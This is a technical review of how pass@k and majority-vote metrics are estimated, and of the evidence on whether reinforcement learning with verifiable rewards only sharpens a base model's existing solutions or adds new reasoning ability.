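Pass@10 is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on how the wrong answers are distributed. That distribution can determine whether the majority vote is correct. When one wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, drawing more samples makes the vote less likely to be correct, because the correct answer has a better chance of winning by luck in a small sample.

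Majority-voting accuracy usually levels off at moderate values of k. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that Minerva reached 97% of its large-k voting accuracy with 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K, while pass@k kept rising. They estimate very roughly that 64 samples identify the model's most likely answer with confidence only if it leads the next one by about 25 percentage points. When the lead is smaller, the vote can still pick a different answer.

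### Estimating maj@k from a pool of samples

The simplest way to estimate maj@k for different values of k is to draw one pool of n samples, repeatedly choose k of them at random, and record how often their vote is correct. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, did this with random subsets of 64 samples per problem. Choosing each subset without replacement gives an unbiased estimate, as it does for pass@k. Pass@k has a short formula because it depends only on the number of correct samples. Maj@k also depends on how the wrong samples divide among answers, so resampling is easier than exact calculation.

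The estimate is again noisiest when k equals n, especially when the leading answers have similar vote counts. Wilson and colleagues compared majority votes from two independent halves of their samples on the hardest MATH-500 problems, and their figures imply that roughly 6 or 7% of wrong majority votes became correct through resampling alone.

### The gap between maj@k and pass@k

Maj@k can't exceed pass@k, because the vote can choose the correct answer only if some sample contains it. The difference between them is the share of problems on which the model produced the correct answer but a wrong answer won the vote. For the 62-billion-parameter Minerva on MATH, maj@256 was 43.4% and pass@256 was 84.5%, though some of the additional correct answers came from faulty reasoning. The correct answer was among the five most common for 64.9% of problems, so on about half of the problems in the gap,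 it lost the vote but was still one of the model's more common answers.

In a weaker model, almost all the correct answers can be too rare to win a vote. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) reports a small model that got 0.68% of its AIME 2025 samples right after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A vote over 128 samples solved none of the problems, while pass@64 was 19.02%. The gap alone is not enough to tell whether the rare correct answers came from real solutions or luck.

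A low maj@k can also understate what the samples contain. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to read several candidate solutions and write a combined one. It scored 50.00% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.89% for majority voting. Some of this gain may come from the combining model's own ability to solve the problems, so the gain doesn't measure only what the model that wrote the candidates could do.

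### What reinforcement learning does to the vote

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B on about 144,000 mathematics questions. The model had already been through SFT. Accuracy with one answer rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. With repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.7, training raised maj@k on both test sets but not pass@k. A majority vote over 64 samples from DeepSeekMath 7B reached 60.9% on MATH. The researchers concluded that the training had apparently made correct responses more likely without improving the model's "fundamental capabilities".

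In the invented problem with one dominant wrong answer, for example, if training moves ten percentage points of probability from that answer to the correct one, the correct answer leads by 40% to 35%. At large k, majority voting then goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, while pass@10 rises only from 97.2% to 99.4%.

DeepSeekMath is limited evidence about base models because its comparison started from a model that had already been through SFT. The reward also came from a learned model, not directly from a verifier. Shao and colleagues suspected that pass@k stayed flat because they trained only on questions from the SFT data and used ordinary sampling. In 2025, Yue and colleagues made the comparison with true base models.

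*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a much larger gain for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over 16 samples per problem raised the final score to 86.7%. The fair comparison is between the single-sample scores, a gain of 62 points, because the 86.7% also includes the benefit of voting. A vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same test only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

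More recent experiments compare majority voting in the base model and in its trained version. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT, and drew 16 samples for each AIME 2024 problem.

| Measure on AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 12.50% | 23.13% |
| Maj@16 | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| Pass@16 | 36.67% | 40.00% |

The majority vote was correct on 8 of the 30 problems, up from 5, and pass@16 rose from 11 to 12. This is the same pattern as in DeepSeekMath, but 30 problems are too few to be convincing alone. Wilson and colleagues trained the same base model for 20 steps with rewards based on the correct answers, and its maj@64 on the larger MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 84.5%.

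This rise in majority-vote accuracy is evidence against the simplest account of reinforcement learning, in which training only makes each problem's most frequent answer more frequent. That would improve accuracy with one sample but leave majority-vote accuracy at large k almost unchanged. Training must therefore have changed which answer was most frequent on some problems. Still, accuracy with one sample rose by 26.2 points in the same run, compared with 9.9 for the vote, so voting removed more than half of the trained model's advantage over the base model.

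Wilson and colleagues also trained the base model without an answer key, by rewarding agreement with its own most frequent answer. The base model's vote was wrong on 66 of the hardest-level MATH-500 problems. After training, the vote was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling would produce. The training used other problems, so the corrections must have come from changes that carried over to these. A wrong vote is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve a problem. But maj@64 on the whole test set rose only to 77.2%. The result also may not hold for other model families, because Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

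### Grouping programs by what they do

Majority voting doesn't work directly on free-form code, because two correct programs almost never match character for character and nearly every program would get one vote. Wang and colleagues noted that their method could extend to open-ended text given a good way to tell whether two responses agree. For programs, a practical test is whether they produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

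*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that works this way. It first discards the sampled programs that fail the example tests in the problem statement, the same filter that Chen and colleagues applied to Codex. This removes about 99% of the programs but can still leave thousands. A separate model then writes new test inputs from the problem description. The system runs every remaining program on these inputs and groups programs that produce identical outputs. It doesn't need the correct outputs, and even invalid inputs can help, because it only checks whether outputs match.

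AlphaCode then submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. This order worked best in the AlphaCode experiments, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. Wang and colleagues gave the same reasoning for numerical answers. It has the same weakness here, because if most programs are based on the same misreading of the problem, they form the largest group.

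AlphaCode's procedure is more lenient than maj@k, which would allow only one submission, from the largest group. It also uses example tests, which provide outside information about correctness that isn't available when voting on mathematics answers. AlphaCode had been fine-tuned on contest solutions, so its results don't show how well a base model's programs would agree.

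## The view that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

On this view, a base model can already solve, on some attempt, any problem that its RLVR-trained version can solve, and training only makes the correct solutions more frequent. "Sharpening" means moving probability from the many responses a base model might give to the few that the verifier rewards. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026), who favour a different account, summarise the view in three claims: the base model already contains all the reasoning paths, RLVR makes sampling them more efficient, and RLVR reduces reasoning capacity.

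Pass@k can test these claims. If training adds ability, the trained model should keep its lead at every k. If training only sharpens, the lead should shrink as k grows, because more samples give the base model's rarer solutions more chances to appear. If training also loses some of those solutions, the base model should overtake the trained model at large k. In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues had seen the lead disappear at large k, but their starting model had already been through SFT.

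### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared true base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with trained versions from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that had applied GRPO directly to these base models, using problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarding only correct answers. The test sets were GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier contest in the same series as the AIME), Olympiad (675 harder competition problems) and Minerva (272 questions whose answers often take complicated forms). Both models in each pair had the same prompt without worked examples, temperature (0.6) and token limit (16,384). The researchers drew up to 128 samples per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on AIME and AMC.

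With one sample per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better. As the number of samples per problem, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test set. On Minerva at k = 128, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 24 more problems than its trained version, a lead of about nine percentage points. Minerva's answers are complicated and hard to guess, so lucky guesses are a less likely explanation for that lead.

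To address the objection that SimpleRL-Zoo's training was too weak, Yue and colleagues also tested two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. On AIME 2024 the trained model began nearly 30 points ahead, but the base model eventually passed it. The exact crossover points are less certain than the general pattern, because the largest k on each curve equalled the number of samples drawn.

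The results for code and images followed the same pattern. For code, the researchers compared two RLVR-trained models with their starting models on LiveCodeBench. They also compared one of the pairs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, another set of short Python problems. A program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck, so guessing is a much smaller concern than in mathematics. For images, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on visual mathematics questions, after removing the multiple-choice ones. All these runs began from instruction-tuned or distilled models, not true base models.

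The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025. In their talk at the conference, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a much stronger model that Mistral had trained with RLVR and without distillation from another reasoning model. Its pass@k did not surpass that of its starting model at large k either, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the use of small academic models.

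### Coverage during a training run

To see when the losses arise, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and held back another 821 for testing.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
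| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-back problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Most of the late improvement was therefore specific to the 2,000 training problems, and some of the lost coverage may come from training too long on a small set. Stopping at step 150 would have given a 15-point gain in pass@1 on the held-back problems and a loss of less than one point in pass@256.

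The same experiment weakens the claim that the base model always scores higher at large k. Yue and colleagues repeated the training with five other algorithms: PPO, RLOO, ReMax, Reinforce++ and DAPO. On the held-back problems, Reinforce++ reached a pass@256 of 69.7% and PPO and RLOO reached 69.2%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, where the base model scored 96.2%, all six trained models scored slightly higher. These differences are too small to show that training extended the boundary, but they do mean that training does not inevitably reduce coverage, at least by k = 256. The safer conclusion is that pass@256 hardly moved while pass@1 more than doubled.

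### Which problems each model solves

Two models can have similar pass@k scores and still solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and the RLVR-trained model solved 20, including 19 that the starting model had also solved. The other problem might show a new ability, or the starting model might have solved it with more samples.

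The success rates on individual problems show how the average can rise while coverage falls. On Minerva, training moved many problems from low success rates to rates close to 100%, which raised pass@1. It also increased the number of problems with no correct samples.

A third test examined the responses themselves, by measuring how surprising the trained model's text was to the base model. The measure is perplexity. If the base model gives the tokens of a response the probabilities P₁, P₂, …, P_T, its perplexity is

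exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P_t)

which is 1 when the base model was certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less expected. Yue and colleagues took two AIME 2024 problems and generated 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from its trained version. The base model gave the trained model's responses perplexities in the lower part of the range for its own, so they resembled the text it was most likely to write. The researchers concluded that these reasoning paths already existed in the base model's distribution.

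Two problems are weak evidence for that conclusion, and perplexity is a crude way to test it. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few improbable ones barely change it. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains five tokens to which the base model gives a probability of only 0.001 each. Its perplexity is only 3.5% higher than if those five tokens were certain, but the base model is 10^15 times less likely to write the whole response. Low perplexity shows that the trained model's writing resembles the base model's, but not that the base model would have made every choice on which the solution depends.

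### Diversity, algorithms and distillation

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses more alike, and drawing more samples helps less when they are nearly identical. The trained model might therefore score below the base model at large k only because its samples vary too little at a temperature of 0.6. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until the entropy of its output, a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are, matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, this required a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap.

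Changes to the training did not reverse the result either. Drawing 32 responses per problem instead of 8 gave GRPO more chances to find rare solutions, and pass@128 rose, but not to the base model's level. Limits on computing power ended that run after 220 steps. In another run, a penalty for drifting from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably, though one might expect such a penalty to protect the starting model's coverage.

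To measure how much room sharpening leaves for improvement, Yue and colleagues defined the sampling efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The gap would be zero if the trained model solved as many problems in one attempt as the base model solves in 256. On the 821 held-back problems, it ranged from about 41 points for RLOO to 45 for ReMax across the six algorithms. The researchers took this as a sign that current methods use only part of what the base model offers. On MATH-500, however, the gap was only 21 to 23 points. Because pass@k keeps rising with k, every gap would have been larger with 1,000 samples instead of 256.

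Distillation provides the most useful contrast with RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve lay well above the base model's at both small and large k. The test can therefore detect an expansion in what a model can solve, and RLVR's flat results can't be explained by test sets that left no room for improvement. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to distillation bringing in solutions from another model, while RLVR uses only the model's own.

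They also explain why the comparison with Go is misleading. AlphaGo Zero discovered new strategies through reinforcement learning from scratch, but text has far more possible continuations than Go (roughly 10^10,000 versus 10^768, by their estimates), so random exploration would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes rewards reachable by steering the model towards sensible text. It also keeps the model close to what it already knows, because most responses that stray further are nonsense and earn no reward.

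Yue and colleagues present these results as a finding about current RLVR and leave open whether training on a larger scale could surpass the base model. The SimpleRL-Zoo models, for instance, were trained on school arithmetic and MATH problems, most of which are easier than the AIME problems used in the test. They name better exploration, rewards for intermediate steps and tool use over many turns as possible ways to surpass the base model.

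### The argument from what a model can sample

RLVR is on-policy, meaning the model trains only on responses it has just generated, so it can't be rewarded for a solution it never samples. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem about support, the set of correct responses to which a model gives a probability above zero. According to the theorem, the trained model's support can't extend beyond the base model's.

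The proof goes through training step by step, starting when the base and trained models are identical. Suppose that at some later step the model gives a certain correct response a probability of exactly zero. The model won't generate that response, so the response contributes nothing to the update, and according to the proof its probability stays at zero after this step and every later one. So, as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's.

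The theorem is very weak evidence of a permanent ceiling. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model gives every token a positive probability. With unlimited samples and no top-p cut-off, both models would therefore reach 100% on any problem whose solution fits within the token limit, and a ceiling of 100% rules nothing out.

Wu and colleagues therefore add a version for finite sampling, which ignores responses whose probability is below a small threshold, ε. If a response fails to appear in 8,192 samples, for example, its probability is below about 0.037% with 95% confidence. A response that rare will seldom earn a reward directly, but it can still gain probability that training takes away from incorrect responses. Wu and colleagues bound this growth by a factor of e^(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the length of the response in tokens and K the number of updates. They argue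 that a negligible probability stays negligible when multiplied by any finite number, which is true in the limit as ε approaches zero but not necessarily for a fixed threshold. With η = 0.01, T = 1,000 and K = 100, the factor is e^2,000, so the bound allows even an extremely rare response to become common.

The argument is much stronger as a description of one training run with a limited budget. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, each step used 128 problems with eight responses each, so each of the 2,000 training problems received about 230 samples. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the run has about a 90% chance of producing at least one correct response, ignoring changes in the model during training. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 2%. RLVR on this scale will therefore mostly reinforce responses that could have appeared in a few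 hundred samples from the base model, which fits the observed crossovers well.

But the model uses the same network for every problem, so training on some problems can affect the others. If the model solves each of 2,000 problems once in 10,000 attempts, the run would still find correct responses to about 46 of them. Reinforcing those could make correct responses to the others more likely, and these could then be sampled and reinforced too. The support argument does not rule out such progress over a longer run, but experiments are needed to determine how far it goes.

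Wu and colleagues also derive what ideal sharpening would look like. Among all models that reach a given success rate, the one closest to the base model multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^β, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. A success rate of p becomes

p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p)

With β = 5, a success rate of 1% becomes 60%. The formula raises every rate between 0 and 100%, so an ideally sharpened model would beat its base model at every k, and their curves would never cross. The crossovers must therefore come from ways real training departs from this ideal. For example, training may reinforce the solutions it happens to sample at the expense of rarer ones, or change the model's behaviour on problems it was not trained on.

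Wu and colleagues tested eight RLVR-trained models with up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem, and all eight lost more problems than they gained. One 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 48 and lost 175, out of about 3,400. Larger models lost fewer, and a 14-billion-parameter one gained 8 and lost 23. All eight comparisons started from models that were already fine-tuned. Wu and colleagues also trained a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with DAPO. Its pass@256 fell from 63.2% to 55.1% on Minerva and from 78.2% to 72.9% on Olympiad, but rose by one problem on AIME 2024 and two on AIME 2025. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model raised pass@256 on both Minerva and Olympiad, in line with the distillation result.

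### A base model that borrows a few tokens

If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should differ from the base model in relatively few decisions, and the base model should be able to write the rest of a solution itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. At each step, they gave both models the text so far and compared each model's most likely next token. If the two tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model at a temperature of 0.6. If the tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's token.

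On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model's pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4% when the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. That is about 90% of the way to the trained model's 19.3%. The procedure always began with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, and forcing that one word on the base model recovered 35% of the improvement. The later choices contributed more. When the researchers kept the same opening but inserted the base model's own most likely token wherever the models disagreed, pass@1 reached only 14.7%. The gain therefore depended largely on which tokens the trained model chose, and not just on replacing randomly sampled tokens with the most likely ones.

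The base model wrote 96% of the text, which fits the sharpening view well, but the results at large k fit it less well. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 samples per problem from the base and trained models and 256 from the combination.

| Samples per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
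| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns repeat the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. At k = 1 the trained model is nearly twice as accurate as the base model, but by k = 256 the two are level. The combination stays close to the trained model at k = 1 and pulls ahead as k grows. At k = 256 it leads the trained model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (−0.3 to 10.7). The second interval includes zero, so the evidence that the combination exceeds the base model's coverage is weaker.

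Mixing an accurate model with a varied one is not enough to do well at large k. Zhang and colleagues simulated a mixture in which the trained model wrote each complete response with a probability of 92% and the base model wrote it otherwise. This mixture matched the combination's accuracy at k = 1 but reached only 61.5% at k = 256, about the same as either model alone. The combination's benefit came from mixing the two models' decisions within a response. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B, with 68.3% for the base model, 66.8% for the trained model and 72.5% for the combination.

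The model lost variety during training, but the useful decisions it learned work without most of that loss. The combination gave 9.7 distinct openings in 16 responses, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model. The trained model's own pass@256 therefore understates what its training contributed. It is less clear whether the base model's pass@256 marks a real boundary. Zhang and colleagues point out that the combination is a hybrid of two models and doesn't prove that training created solutions beyond the base model's reach. The comparison is also based on equal numbers of attempts, not equal compute, and the combination runs both models at every token. Doubling the samples from 128 to 256 added 9.1 points for the base model and 6.5 for the combination, so the base model might have caught up with more samples.

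## The view that reinforcement learning adds new ability

Supporters of this view argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not have solved before in any practical number of attempts, so a base model's pass@k does not limit what training can achieve. They accept that many trained models fall behind their base models at large k. They attribute this to short training runs and familiar test problems, and argue that losses on some problems hide gains on others.

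### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, is the best-known case for longer training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises the project's claim that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems it could not solve before, even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a later report from the same team, describes the method. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs, and used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

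Long training runs tend to stall because the model's responses become too alike to compare usefully. To prevent this, the team sampled at a high temperature of 1.2 and added a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. When progress stopped or scores fell, they restarted the optimiser and replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model, so that the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards its starting point. They did eight successive runs this way.

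Average scores with one sample rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model kept putting its answers in a box when the prompt asked for answer tags, so it failed even simple arithmetic tasks. On the harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was also a distilled model, not a true base model.

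Another Nvidia team reported pass@k curves that do not cross. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on responses from DeepSeek-R1 and then applied several stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The final model stayed ahead of the fine-tuned model it started from between k = 8 and k = 128 on two years of AIME problems and two versions of LiveCodeBench. On AIME 2025, its lead shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 points at k = 128, less than one problem is worth. On LiveCodeBench v6, it still led by 5 points at k = 128.

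Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to AIME's small range of possible answers, which makes lucky guesses more likely as k grows. The coding result is therefore stronger evidence, but its estimate at k = 128 is noisy because the researchers drew only 128 programs per problem. Chen Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reports a mathematics retest with a limit of 32,768 tokens. ProRL's model first fell behind its starting model somewhere between k = 12 and k = 63, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter AceReason model showed no statistically supported loss.

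Changing the training objective may also help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a modified objective raised pass@k above the base model's in most settings, even at very large k. In one comparison starting from a true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the model trained with this objective solved every problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained version solved, plus three more, which is too few to establish that training expanded what the model can solve. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger difference for a tool-using agent, which scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with 16.

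### Experiments with known pretraining data

In all of these comparisons, nobody knows exactly what data the model was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training 100-million-parameter models entirely on synthetic arithmetic problems.

Each problem begins as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose links show which quantities depend on which. The number of arithmetic operations in the graph sets the difficulty. A template then turns the graph into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Because the researchers had the graph, they could check every step of a solution. They counted a response as correct only if all its steps and its final answer were right, so lucky guesses got no credit.

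In one study, researchers pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. On new problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128 on problems in that range and even on those with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 points.

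Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning extends ability under two conditions. Pretraining must not have covered the task heavily, and the training problems must lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Training on problems that are too easy mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and the model almost never earns a reward on problems that are too hard.

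The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations are the most important result for the dispute, because the base model almost never solved these problems and training didn't include them. Practice on easier problems carried over to harder ones. The support argument of Wu and colleagues doesn't rule out this kind of progress, and the experiment shows that it can happen. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives the general explanation that a model may have all the component skills for a solution without ever combining them in a sample, and that training can teach the combination.

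A second experiment shows how much depends on those components. The researchers varied how often pretraining included simple two-operation problems in an unfamiliar story setting. With none of these problems, or only 0.1%, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer to that setting. With 1%, it transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that Yue and colleagues saw no gain at large k because they tested on mathematics and code, which pretraining already covers well. This is plausible but incomplete, since in Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH experiment the base model left about 31% of the held-out problems unsolved, yet none of the six algorithms meaningfully raised pass@256. One possible reason is that those runs didn't select training problems at the edge of the model's ability, but an experiment on 100-million-parameter models can't confirm this.

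Abdulsalam and colleagues used a different artificial task, in which a model shortens a string of symbols step by step until one symbol remains. Pretraining taught only single steps. For the harder problems, even the shortest solution made of single steps exceeded the limit of 256 tokens, so the model had to find shortcuts. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", a shortcut can replace "bae" with "a" directly.

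At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 samples each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final symbol in the correct format, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 samples, although they were harder than any it had trained on. Valid shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at around 12,500, which supports the argument for longer runs.

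The token limit made these problems hard. With more room, the pretrained model might have solved some of them one step at a time, so the new ability is a more compact procedure, not an understanding of new rules. But the researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model could find compact solutions within 16 samples that it had rarely produced in 1,024 samples before.

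### Better responses without greater coverage

Training might also produce new kinds of responses without enabling a model to solve more problems. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found that RLVR did not raise pass@256 for two small base models. On MATH-500, pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and stayed at 95.8% for Qwen2.5-3B.

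Kim and colleagues then tested whether RLVR had only made the base model's existing correct responses more frequent. If so, fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct responses should have worked about as well. This fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training problems from 64.0% to 74.7%, but on the test problems only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning the same base model on the RLVR-trained model's responses raised test accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RLVR-trained model's 74.8%. They conclude that RLVR had produced high-quality responses that were absent from the base model's output.

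The experiment shows that the trained model's responses are better to learn from, but it doesn't show that they were new. The base model might have occasionally written similar responses, among many correct but less useful ones. A random sample of its correct responses would then contain too few of the more useful ones to make much difference.

Their results also suggest why better responses didn't lead to greater coverage. Of 18 test problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, 11 stayed in that range after training and three dropped to zero. Hard problems seldom give GRPO anything to reinforce, while training on easier problems keeps changing the network and can make correct answers to the hard ones even less likely.

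### Problems kept, lost, gained and never solved

A model can gain new ability even if its pass@k falls, because it may start solving some problems and stop solving others. To count gains and losses separately, researchers sample answers to each problem before and after training and sort the problems into four groups. Kept problems have at least one correct sample both times, lost problems only before training, gained problems only after it, and the rest have none either time.

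Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained the model on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes through the data and tracked 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and Olympiad, with 256 samples per problem. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives the same kind of count for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs, although that comparison started from a fine-tuned model.

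| Comparison | Kept | Lost | Gained | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues, mathematics | 559 | 152 | 38 | 227 |
| *AuXSpec*, program specifications | about 256 | 1 | 33 | 10 |

Pass@256 fell overall in mathematics, but the trained model solved 38 problems that the base model had not. There were 70 such problems after the second epoch, so later training lost many of the early gains. In AuXSpec, almost all the changes were newly solved problems, which shows that reinforcement learning can add new solutions without losing many others.

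Chen, Zheng and colleagues explain the losses as overtraining. If a model's true success rate on a training problem is one in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on the problem can make the model more reliable but can't noticeably raise that pass@256. It can also narrow the model's responses and make it less likely to solve other problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and Olympiad rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

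To test the explanation, they trained separate models on problems that the current model had solved zero, one, four or eight times in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the two harder test sets they compared, while training on problems with more successes could produce progressively larger declines. This is stronger evidence than the counts alone because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the expected effect.

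GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all responses fail. To train on problems with no successes, the researchers used a different update that makes every sampled wrong response less probable, which leaves more probability for other responses, including correct ones. Some of these problems were also within the model's ability. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts still has about an 87% chance of failing eight attempts in a row.

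The researchers then designed a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. Its pass@256 matched the base model's on Olympiad, at 78.5%, and was nearly the same on Minerva, at 81.1% compared with 80.9%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. Pass@1 improved on every test set, including by 8.6 points on Olympiad. The losses at large k are therefore avoidable, but the method mostly preserved the base model's coverage without extending it, except on the very small AIME set.

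### What zero successes can mean

Supporters of the sharpening view reply that the base model may already have been able to solve a gained problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 256 samples will contain no correct answer 77% of the time. Kim and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 256 samples only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning can work with such a rate.

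The four groups can therefore change without any change in the model. If 100 problems each have a success rate of one in 1,000 both before and after training, about 17 will appear to be gained and 17 lost by chance. Chance gains and losses balance on average, so the 152 losses and 38 gains in the mathematics experiment are good evidence that training reduced coverage. The 38 gains are weaker evidence of new ability, because they are only 14% of the 265 problems with no success before training. Resampling alone produced 19% in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, although the models, problems and sample sizes differ. A better control would be to sample the same base model twice and count the apparent gains.

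Chen, Zheng and colleagues address this by counting the correct samples for each gained problem. If the success rate hasn't changed, a single correct sample is equally likely to fall in either batch, but five would all fall in the later batch only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 gained problems, 17 had at least two correct samples and three had at least five. A few such cases could still arise by chance because the researchers looked at many problems. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five correct samples before training, so the evidence for losses is much stronger here too.

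The method used to mark answers can also change which group a problem is placed in. The tracking experiment implies a pass@256 of 71% for the base model on Olympiad, but the paper's main results give 78.5%, probably because the two used different rules for finding the final answer in a response. A problem can therefore appear to be gained when training has only changed the format of the model's answers.

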